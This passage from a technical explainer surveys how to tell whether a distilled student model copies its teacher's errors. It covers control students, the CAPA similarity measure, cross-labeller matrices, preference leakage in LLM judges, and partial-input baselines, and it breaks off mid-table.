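The developer can find out by training a *control student* from the same base model on the same reviews, but with labels from people or from another teacher. Both students then label the 150 reviews that the original teacher got wrong. Suppose the control gives the teacher's wrong label on 60 of them, or 40%. The original student's 80% is 40 percentage points higher, and this excess is the evidence of copying. The difficulty of the reviews and the habits of the base model cannot explain the excess, because they affect both students.

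The margin of error on the excess depends on how many mistakes the two students share. It is about 8 points if the original student also made all 60 of the control's mistakes, and about 13 points if it made only 30 of them, the fewest possible. These margins do not include chance differences between training runs, so it is worth training several students of each kind.

Either source of labels for the control can distort the excess. A control trained on human labels will often be a better classifier because its labels contain less noise. It may therefore avoid some of the teacher's mistakes, and the excess may overstate how many specific errors the student copied. A control trained by another teacher of similar accuracy avoids this problem, but the two teachers may share habits. If both take sarcastic praise literally, both students will probably learn to do so, and subtracting the control's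 count will hide the copying.

Developers also can't easily tell from public information which models are independent. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A developer should therefore compare a possible second teacher's mistakes on the audited reviews with the first teacher's before choosing it.

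### What comparisons with controls have found

In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained particle-physics classifiers to pick out sprays of particles that came from a top quark. They paired each of six teachers with five kinds of student. Each student learned from both true labels and the teacher's probabilities, while its control learned from true labels alone. In all 30 combinations, the student repeated more of its teacher's false positives than the control did.

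The excess was usually modest. With the strongest teacher, a plain transformer control that had learned nothing from that teacher still made 211 of its roughly 310 false positives, or about two thirds. The student made 235 of them, or about three quarters. However, the student made only 100 false positives that the teacher did not make, compared with 303 for the control. The student had copied some mistakes but was still much better overall, so an excess alone is not a reason to reject a teacher.

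Agarwal and colleagues also looked at cases where one teacher gave a false positive and another did not. Students were more likely to make the mistake if they had learned from the teacher that made it. The difficulty of the case is unlikely to explain this, because the students being compared judged the same case.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) tested students on images altered to fool the teacher. The images fooled students of that teacher 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the training method, but they also fooled an independently trained student 44.2% of the time, so much of the shared weakness again existed without any copying. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, a different kind of image model, learning from the teacher made almost no difference to how often the student was fooled.

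In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured how much more often students agreed with the teacher than controls did, separately for items the teacher got right and wrong. One of their experiments used small language models that predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Compared with the best control, students agreed with the teacher up to 10 percentage points more often where it was wrong, but just over 2 points more often where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that students take on the teacher's errors disproportionately. Part of the difference may arise because a control usually agrees already with the teacher on most items the teacher gets right, which leaves less room for agreement to increase.

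In an image experiment, students agreed with their teachers on wrong answers more often than the controls did, but the excess was only about 0.2 points. The teachers were right on 99.98% of their training images, and the students trained on the same images. The researchers then trained new teachers on randomly distorted versions of the images. These teachers were more accurate on new images but right on only 84% of their training images, and the excess rose to about 12 points.

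A likely reason is that the original teachers made almost no mistakes on the images used to train the students, so there was little to copy. But when a developer uses a teacher to label new reviews, the teacher's mistakes enter the student's training data at their normal rate. So a low excess in an experiment that reuses the teacher's training data is not very reassuring.

The student's size also mattered. In the Shakespeare experiment, widening the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to its full width increased the excess on correct answers about 2.4-fold and the excess on wrong answers more than fivefold. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer mistakes, which seems to conflict with this result, but their students were larger than their teachers, while these were at most the same size. A student approaching its teacher's size may simply be getting better at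 reproducing the teacher.

### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Developers may also want a single measure of how similar two models are, for example when choosing a teacher. Raw agreement is unsuitable because it rises with accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced *error consistency*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

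Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the models' probabilities, so that a near tie between two options does not count as much as a confident choice. The formula is

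CAPA = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* the agreement expected by chance. If *p*₁(*y*) and *p*₂(*y*) are the probabilities that the models give to answer *y*, then

*A* = mean over items of Σ *p*₁(*y*) *p*₂(*y*)

*C* = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × mean over items of 1/(*k* − 1).

*p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and *k* is the number of possible answers. The second part of *C* assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong answers. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. A negative value means that they agree less often, and the maximum is 1.

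If only the final labels are available, each model's chosen label gets a probability of 1. In the running example, *A* is 0.92 and *C* is 0.85 × 0.83 + 0.15 × 0.17 = 0.731, so the CAPA between student and teacher is 0.189/0.269, or about 0.70. If the control student is also 83% accurate, it agrees with the teacher on 80% of reviews and has a CAPA of about 0.26.

The score of 0.70 can be read as the share of answers that the student copied if two conditions hold. The models must be equally accurate, and one of them must copy a fixed share of the other's responses and otherwise respond independently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for error consistency, which is the same as CAPA in this two-class case. Hard reviews break the second condition, which is how the control can score 0.26 without having learned from the teacher. CAPA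 corrects for overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between items, so it needs a control for the same reason as the repetition rate does.

Klein and colleagues also show that these measures are noisy. When the true error consistency is 0.5, the 95% interval can span about 0.2 even with 400 items, and it is wider for models that are almost always right. The estimates also tend to be too low when there are few items and the models are very accurate. They say the same concerns apply to CAPA.

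### Choosing a teacher that makes different mistakes

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study which teachers help a student most. They paired four small teachers (1 to 3 billion parameters) with three larger students (7 to 9 billion) on 15 language tasks. The teachers had already learned each task from true labels, and their accuracy averaged 79.2%. The students averaged 75.1% before training on the teachers' labels and 82.5% afterwards.

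Students gained more when their mistakes had been less similar to the teacher's before training. The correlation between this similarity, measured by CAPA, and the gain was −0.85. It weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher. That difference therefore explained much of the original correlation, though the remaining correlation was still statistically significant. They acknowledge that they did not show that similarity itself reduces the gain.

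They suggest that a dissimilar teacher helps because the two models have learned different things. To test this, they also trained the students on true labels and compared the results item by item. Where the teacher was wrong but the student trained on true labels was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it evidently had not picked up many of the teacher's mistakes. Where the teacher was right but the student trained on true labels was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time, presumably because it had learned something from the teacher that the other student had not learned from the true labels.

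These results suggest an easy check to run before training. If the base model can already attempt the task, the developer can compare its mistakes on audited reviews with those of several possible teachers. Among equally accurate teachers, the one with the lowest CAPA with the base model is probably the best choice.

Such teachers may be harder to find among the strongest models. Across 130 models on two benchmarks, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions than on easy ones, so they do not think difficulty explains the trend.

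### Mistakes that the audit labels miss

A repetition rate includes only the teacher mistakes that the audit labels reveal. Suppose the annotators also take sarcastic praise literally in 30 of the 1,000 reviews. The table then counts those reviews as correct for both teacher and student, so neither the repetition rate nor the excess includes them. A low excess is evidence that the student did not copy the mistakes in the sample of 150, but it does not measure whether the student copied mistakes that the annotators share with the teacher.

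Using another language model as the annotator increases this risk. When Kim and colleagues scored models against another model's answers instead of the true ones, wrong answers that both models gave counted as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company. An audit of this kind would be most likely to miss the mistakes that are most common among language models.

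## Changing the labeller between training and test

A second model's labels can help show whether a student has learned something specific to its own labeller, though they are a poor substitute for the truth. To test this, a developer has several models label the same reviews, trains one student on each set of labels, and scores every student against every labeller on held-out reviews. The results form a matrix with a row for each student and a column for each labeller. The diagonal entries are the usual held-out agreement rates between each student and its own labeller, and the other entries measure how well each student predicts a labeller it did not learn from.

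### Reading the matrix

Suppose that labellers A and B give different labels to 120 of 1,000 held-out reviews. A's student could reach the familiar 92% agreement with A in quite different ways:

| | Disputed reviews given A's label | Disputed reviews given B's label | Agreement on the other 880 | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible student | 110 | 10 | 810 | 92% | 82% |
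| Second possible student | 60 | 60 | 860 | 92% | 92% |

The first student has learned something that separates A from B, and the second has not. If B's student behaves like the first, the matrix has 92% on the diagonal and 82% off it. If B's student behaves like the second, the scores within each row are even. In that case, what the students learned is common to both labellers, but it may be the task or a shared error, such as taking sarcastic praise literally.

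An uneven row can also have a simpler cause, such as one labeller being easier to predict than the other. If *M*ᴀʙ is the agreement of A's student with labeller B, and so on, the following contrast removes that effect:

labeller-specific gain = ½ × (*M*ᴀᴀ + *M*ʙʙ − *M*ᴀʙ − *M*ʙᴀ)

An easy labeller raises both entries in its column by about the same amount, and a well-trained student raises both entries in its row, so these effects cancel. In the example with the strong diagonal, the gain is 10 points. With two classes, the gain cannot exceed the share of disputed reviews, which is 12 points here, so 10 is close to the maximum.

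This limit matters when the labellers rarely differ. In *Maya a1* (2026), a Gemma model relabelled test items that a Qwen model had labelled, without access to Qwen's labels. Their agreement ranged from 94.4% to 99.1% across four test sets. In the sentiment set they differed on only one of 106 items, so a matrix could provide almost no evidence of what a student had copied.

The matrix also covers only the labelled task. According to *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), students picked up their teachers' value preferences from answers to ordinary task questions, including school mathematics problems. A developer who scored those students only on mathematics would not notice that their value preferences had changed.

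Some studies test each classifier only on labels from the source it was trained on. Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, trained classifiers to recognise distorted thinking, such as drawing sweeping conclusions from one failure, in people's messages to therapists. On the yes-or-no version of the task, a classifier trained and tested on GPT-4's labels reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for one trained and tested on human labels. This suggests that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict, but not that they are better. When three experts reviewed 101 messages on which the two sets of labels differed, each expert chose the human and GPT-4 labels about equally often.

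### Human annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, raised the same problem for data written by people. They studied two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and CommonsenseQA on everyday knowledge. They also studied MNLI, a much larger set in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A few crowdworkers wrote most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, one of 84 annotators wrote 24% of the questions.

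They first gave a BERT classifier the annotator's identity along with each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, though the CommonsenseQA gain was not statistically significant. Next, they trained BERT to recognise the most productive annotators from the text alone. Its F1 scores were 0.76 to 0.91 on CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 on MNLI. In some data sets, a model can therefore often identify who wrote an example from its text and use that person's habits to choose an answer.

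Geva and colleagues then tested classifiers on examples from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size for all five groups of unseen annotators. On the other two data sets, it was lower for about half the groups and higher for the rest.

Such a drop may occur because the new annotator's habits are unfamiliar to the model, or because that person writes harder questions. To separate these causes, Geva and colleagues started with a training set that contained no examples from one annotator, and repeated this for each of the five most productive annotators. They then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the person's examples from the test data into training, and removed the same number of other examples to keep the training set the same size. Accuracy on the person's remaining questions should rise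 quickly if the questions were unfamiliar, but not much if they were just hard.

On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators. For the most productive OpenBookQA annotator, the smallest step was only about 130 questions. On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, which suggests that difficulty explained most of the differences there. But the gains do not prove the classifiers learned only irrelevant habits. An annotator who wrote many questions about magnets, for example, would also have taught the classifier something about magnets.

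When several models label the same reviews, the texts are equally difficult for every student, but one model's labels may be harder to predict. In the matrix, B's own student serves the same purpose as the moved examples. If B's student agrees with B on 92% of reviews but A's student agrees with B on only 82%, B's labels can be learned and A's student has not learned them. If B's student also reaches only 82%, B's labels are just hard to predict.

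In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied ten annotators who had written five-option questions about television clips. For each annotator, they trained a language model on 1,980 of that person's questions and tested it on 220 questions by each of the ten. The models saw the questions and answer options but not the clips. Most models did worse on other annotators' questions than on new questions by their own annotator, although scores on the latter ranged from 24.6%, hardly better than guessing, to 90%.

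One annotator was an exception, because models trained on almost anyone's labels predicted this person's well. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on nine annotators and tested it on the tenth, accuracy was 23 points higher for this person than when all ten appeared in both sets, but 1.7 to 20.6 points lower for the other nine. A model trained on this annotator alone scored 90% on their labels, compared with about 74% for the model trained on the other nine. The other models' high scores on this person's labels may therefore not mean that they had learned something general.

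### When the labeller is also the judge

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two free-text answers is better. If the judge also wrote one student's training data, it may favour that student's answers for features unrelated to quality. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this effect and measured it with a small version of the matrix.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 requests, and a separate copy of a student model was trained on each set of answers. The two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, were versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, chosen so that earlier training on another model's answers would not affect the results. The students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805). For every pair of students, the models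 that had produced their training answers judged which student's answers were better.

Let WR(*i*, *j*) be the share of comparisons that student *i* wins according to judge *j*, where student *i* learned from model *i*. The *preference leakage score* compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

AVG(*i*, *j*) = ½ × [WR(*i*, *i*) + WR(*i*, *j*)]

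score = ½ × [(WR(*i*, *i*) − AVG(*i*, *j*)) / AVG(*i*, *j*) + (WR(*j*, *j*) − AVG(*j*, *i*)) / AVG(*j*, *i*)]

In one comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini as the judge. The average is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the average of 54.05%. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

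The matrix contrast for the same four win rates is 18.3 points. The two measures nearly match because the students were about equally good. If one student had won only 20% of comparisons on average, the same 18.3-point difference between the judges would have given a score of about 29%. Scores from unevenly matched students therefore need careful interpretation.

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

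| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Li and colleagues asked the judges to pick out their own students' answers, and the judges did no better than chance. But in 82.4% of cases, a BERT classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer. The students had therefore picked up different habits, and these were recognisable, as the crowdworkers' habits were.

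Smaller students generally scored higher. In the LLaMA-3 family, the average fell from 26.8% for a student with 1 billion parameters to 23.4% for one with 8 billion. The trend was less regular among Qwen-2.5 students, where the 3-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that small models may learn mainly the most common features, such as format.

Diluting the training data also lowered the score. Li and colleagues replaced some of each teacher's answers with text written by people or by a mixture of other models, keeping the total at 30,000 examples. They varied the teacher's share from 10% to 70%. The score rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

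How the students learned made a larger difference. The average score was 23.6% for students that learned to write the teachers' answers. It was 5.2% when the teachers only marked which of two answers they preferred and the students trained on those preferences.

### What a score near zero can mean

The result for GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 does not seem to be due to chance in a single run. Three repeated runs with Mistral students gave average scores of 0.5% and 0.2% on the two benchmarks, and new instructions for the judges moved the scores only slightly, to between −1.2% and 4.5%. Neither judge therefore seems to favour its own student.

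But the score measures only how far the two judges differ, so adding the same bias to both judges' win rates doesn't change the matrix contrast. Suppose both judges find that GPT-4o's student wins 55% of comparisons. The score is zero if human readers would also put the figure at 55%, and it is still zero if they would put it at 45% and both judges are overrating, for example, long answers with many bullet points.

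The Claude results suggest that the three judges don't all have the same preferences. The score was near zero when LLaMA-3.3 was paired with either GPT-4o or Claude, but 10% to 12% when GPT-4o and Claude were paired with each other. If all three had the same preferences, that last score should have been near zero too. Another possible explanation for the near-zero scores is that some pairs of students write so similarly, at least in the respects that affect the judges' choices, that the judges have little to disagree over.

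Deciding between these explanations requires judgments from outside the pair. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions and took the majority view. Relative to that view, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o second and LLaMA-3.3 least. But with 100 questions, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a modest bias that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 share.

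### Remedies and a study that found no leakage

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the judge's favouritism on human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student related to GPT-4. They measured how often the judge wrongly preferred the related student's answer, minus how often it made the opposite mistake. This difference was 17.8 points without any correction, about the same when they warned the judge against favouritism (18.3) or paraphrased the text (18.7), and slightly lower when the judge reasoned step by step (15.6).

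Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias increased the difference to 20.7. The best method estimated the bias separately for each kind of comparison, using similar held-out examples. It cut the difference to 7.3, which is a useful improvement but still far from eliminating it.

Rewriting the answers worked better in a separate test that used the leakage score. For GPT and Gemini, removing stylistic features lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Surface habits seem to cause much of the leakage, though it is unclear why paraphrasing failed in the other test.

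Leakage may not occur in every case. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used examples written by Claude to train two small models to coach dental hygiene students, then had five LLM judges score the results on seven measures. They checked whether the gap between judges from different model families changed as the number of training examples rose from 1,000 to 3,800. They would have reported bias only if the change differed from zero in the predicted direction for both trained models, and no judge met that standard.

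This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Both students learned from Claude, so the study could not compare them with students of another teacher. If 1,000 examples were enough to teach most of Claude's style, the gap would hardly grow with more examples. DeShong and colleagues also had the judges score each answer separately, which may leave less room for favouritism than having them choose between two similar answers.

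### Choosing a second labeller

A second labeller should come from a different model family. When Li and colleagues replaced the judges GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the two teachers, the average score was still 8.9%. With the more distant GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro it was 2.8%, though these older models may also have been less sensitive judges. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models from different companies may still make decisions in similar ways if one learned from the other's output.

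The second labeller also needs its own prompt, because two unrelated models can make the same mistake by following the same faulty instructions. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) gave Llama and Gemma identical instructions for classifying reports of political violence in Pakistan. Llama labelled 15 of 50 miscellaneous incidents as assassinations, and Gemma did the same for nine of those 15 and none of the other 35. The instructions counted any body found with bullet wounds as an assassination, without requiring evidence that the killer had singled out the victim. Other errors were specific to one model. For instance, Llama often put riots in the miscellaneous class, but Gemma seldom did.

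A new prompt may describe a slightly different task, so the developer should keep the definition fixed, vary the wording and the examples, and then check the new labels against a few audited reviews. Even a clarification can affect models differently. In another of Tai and Li's tests, an added rule raised Gemma's F1 by 0.044 on the class it was meant to help but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

A test labeller from a different model family, given a different prompt, is more likely to make different errors from the training labeller, but the developer still needs evidence that it does. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 why pupils had gone wrong in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and labels that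 two people had agreed on together. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports the same pattern for ratings of classroom teaching.

Students trained on labels from Cohn and colleagues' three models would probably produce fairly uniform rows, even where all three models misread the pupil. But people also found the task hard. The two annotators' agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so some of the gap between models and people may come from unclear cases. The three models also had the same instructions and examples, which could account for some of their agreement.

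Finally, a student's score may drop because the new labeller is worse. Suppose that A's student would agree with B on 92% of reviews, but that B also flips 10% of its labels at random. Agreement falls to

0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 ≈ 84%,

although the student has learned nothing peculiar to A. B's own student cannot predict the flips either, so its agreement with B falls by about as much and the matrix contrast stays near zero.

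It also helps to score the first labeller directly against the second. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used Llama's ratings to train models that rank children's stories by how well they reflect a given culture, and used a different model, Yi, only for testing. On a measure of agreement with Yi's ratings that has a maximum of 1, random order scored 0.57 and Llama's ratings scored 0.69. Several of the trained models scored below 0.58. Since Llama's ratings agreed with Yi's to some extent, poor labels alone cannot explain these low scores.

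These comparisons cannot show which labeller is right if the worse one errs systematically. If A were always correct and B followed a consistent but wrong rule on 120 of 1,000 reviews, students that copied them perfectly would produce a strong diagonal, even though A's student had learned only the task. To find out which labeller is right, the developer can have people label only the 120 disputed reviews, which takes one person about an hour and a half. The first student in the example gave A's label on 110 of them. If people find that A was wrong on 50, the student repeated at least 40 of those mistakes, but if A was wrong on only 10, the student may have repeated none.

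## Removing or editing parts of the input

A developer can also test for copying by changing the input text instead of the labeller. If a model can predict the labels without information that the task requires, the data contain a shortcut. If an edit changes the correct answer but not the student's answer, the student has probably learned a shortcut.

### Hiding what the task needs

A *partial-input baseline* is a separate model trained and tested with part of every input removed. The developer removes something the task should require, then compares this model's score with the full-input model's and with the score from always giving the most common label.

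Much of the early work used natural language inference (NLI), the task in the MNLI data described earlier. Each item has two sentences, a *premise* followed by a *hypothesis*, and the task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). If the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", then "There are two women outdoors" follows from it and "Two women are swimming in a pool" contradicts it. The answer should depend on both sentences, as *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues.

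In practice, the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. For SNLI, a standard NLI dataset, crowdworkers read an image caption and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. According to *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), they tended to write the true ones by dropping details such as gender or number, and the possibly true ones by adding a purpose. The false ones often contained a word like "not" or "nobody".

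Language models leave even stronger clues. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the crowdworkers' instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent:

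| Classifier trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

On the data each model generated, the classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy without the premises. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's items by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for the crowdworkers, so bad labels do not explain GPT-4's figure. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, presumably because few people in photographs are swimming. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a simple classifier that used only ten chosen words was right more than 60% of the time on each model's data. Some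 clues came from the prompt, whose example of a neutral sentence contained "Someone" and "catch", two of the words that gave away Llama's neutral sentences.

The clues also carried over from one writer to another. The classifier trained on Llama's sentences predicted 81% of GPT-4's labels, and the one trained on people's sentences did better on GPT-4's data than on people's. GPT-4 apparently uses many of the same shortcuts as crowdworkers, but more regularly. Tests that change the labeller can therefore mislead, because a classifier that never sees the premise, and so cannot judge whether one sentence follows from another, can still score well on data from another company's model.

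### Who wrote the text

In these experiments, the model was given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so clues to the label could enter the text itself. A teacher that only labels existing reviews cannot add such clues. A high partial-input score then means that either the teacher's labels or the true answers follow a cue in the part of the input that was kept.

Independent labels can separate the two explanations. Suppose a model is given only the titles of reviews and agrees with the teacher on 88% of the 1,000 audited reviews. If it also matches the audit labels on 88%, the titles are good evidence of whether a review is favourable. If it matches them on only 76%, the teacher's labels follow the titles more closely than the truth does. With two classes, the 12-point difference equals the share of reviews on which the title-only model repeats a teacher mistake minus the share on which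 it corrects one. The teacher made 150 mistakes, so the title-only model must have repeated 135 and corrected 15, and most of the teacher's mistakes would be predictable from the titles alone.

A labelling rule can also create a cue in text that nobody wrote for a dataset. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks in which a model must find the step where an AI agent's work went wrong. In τ-bench, which tests agents on tasks such as airline bookings, replaying the run could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the label followed a convention and usually marked the point where the agent gave up. Choosing the last step every time was therefore almost always correct where few failures had a verified step. On failures with a verified step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

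Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, compared inserted and natural errors within one such benchmark, AFTraj. Of its 163 failures, 108 came from errors that the benchmark's makers had inserted and 55 from the agents' own mistakes. A classifier that read only the words of one step at a time found 65.7% of the inserted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1, which could read all the steps so far, found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Both scored 50.3% overall, so the difference shows only when the two kinds of error are scored separately. Part of the gap may reflect subject matter, because all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural ones came from other tasks. But in a larger comparison within one kind of task, the words of a step were more useful than its position and layout for finding inserted errors, but not natural ones.

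Data can contain shortcuts even when the partial-input score is low. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes NLI data with one code word added to the premise and another to the hypothesis, so that the two words together identified the label but neither did alone. In the most extreme version, no model that saw only one sentence could beat chance, while a model that saw both could get every answer right without doing any inference.

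### Readers of activations

The same method can test models that are meant to describe another model's internal state. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied a model trained to answer questions about the activations of a target model. Both were copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The questions covered six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was an ordinary copy of Llama given the original text and the question but no activations.

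The reader and the baseline both scored 0.64 on average. With Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the reader scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.68. A high score on these questions therefore did not require information from inside the target model beyond the text that model had read. The baseline had no special training for the task, and its longer answers were at a disadvantage because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of each reply.

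Equal scores did not rule out that the reader was using the activations in some other way. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the target model on made-up facts about imaginary people, such as their countries and favourite foods, and checked that it had learned them. The reader, which had not been trained on these facts, answered none of the questions correctly. They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the reader had been trained on the facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one was right on 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the kind of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of possibilities, but even the guesses must have come from the reader's own training, since the target had never been trained on those answers.

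These results show that a developer should include a text-only baseline and some questions whose answers can only come from the target model. The results concern small models and mostly short factual answers, so they do not show that activation readers are useless.

### Checking whether the full model takes the shortcut

A strong baseline proves that a shortcut exists, but not that the student uses it, because the baseline is a different model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, point out that hiding the premise from the full model would not show this either. The model has never seen an item without a premise, so it may behave oddly for that reason alone. A better test keeps the input complete and changes the part that the model may be ignoring.

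In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report that their model was right on 70% of SNLI items given only the hypothesis and on 91% given both sentences. They chose items that simple shortcut models got right and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct answer changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had her walking the ox in a green field, and the new one had her riding it across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and get the edited item wrong.

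The full model labelled 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI items correctly for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% when the answer changed from "neutral" to "follows". It had evidently learned to use the premise despite the clues in its training data. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs".

Elazar and colleagues automated the test by replacing each premise with one from another item. Two unrelated sentences should almost always get the answer "neutral", so the researchers counted how often a model changed an answer such as "contradiction" after the swap. They ran similar tests on ten data sets and found that reliance on partial cues depended mainly on the data. GPT-3 became less sensitive to the swap when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its test accuracy improved.

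A student model can depend almost completely on a cue that predicts its training labels. In part of another benchmark that Xu and Gao studied, the software that inserted each error also left the agent's later steps without written reasoning. The last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Four models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels found the faulty step in at least 99.7% of runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the empty steps after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

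At most 8.4% of the trained models' answers moved to the new last step with reasoning. A developer who counted only the answers that followed the cue would have concluded that the models hardly used it, so the loss in accuracy is worth measuring too.

### Paired edits

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset builders also make small edits to their test items, usually ones that change the correct label. They call the edited versions of an item a *contrast set*. In one film review, for example, a "promising" premise became "perfect", the "copious" gags became "hilarious", and a failure to connect with the audience became a deep connection.

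They did this for ten data sets, usually spending one to three minutes per edit. Model scores fell by 5 to 26 points. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got both the original and edited versions of a review right 77.8% of the time. People did about equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

These edits keep most of the surface wording and change the answer. A developer who suspects a particular habit can pair them with edits that do the opposite, changing the style and keeping the answer. Combining the two gives four versions of each review. Here the suspected habit is treating words of praise as proof of a favourable review:

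| Review | Right label | Student that learned the task | Student that learned the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Wonderful, it still works after a year" | Positive | Positive | Positive |
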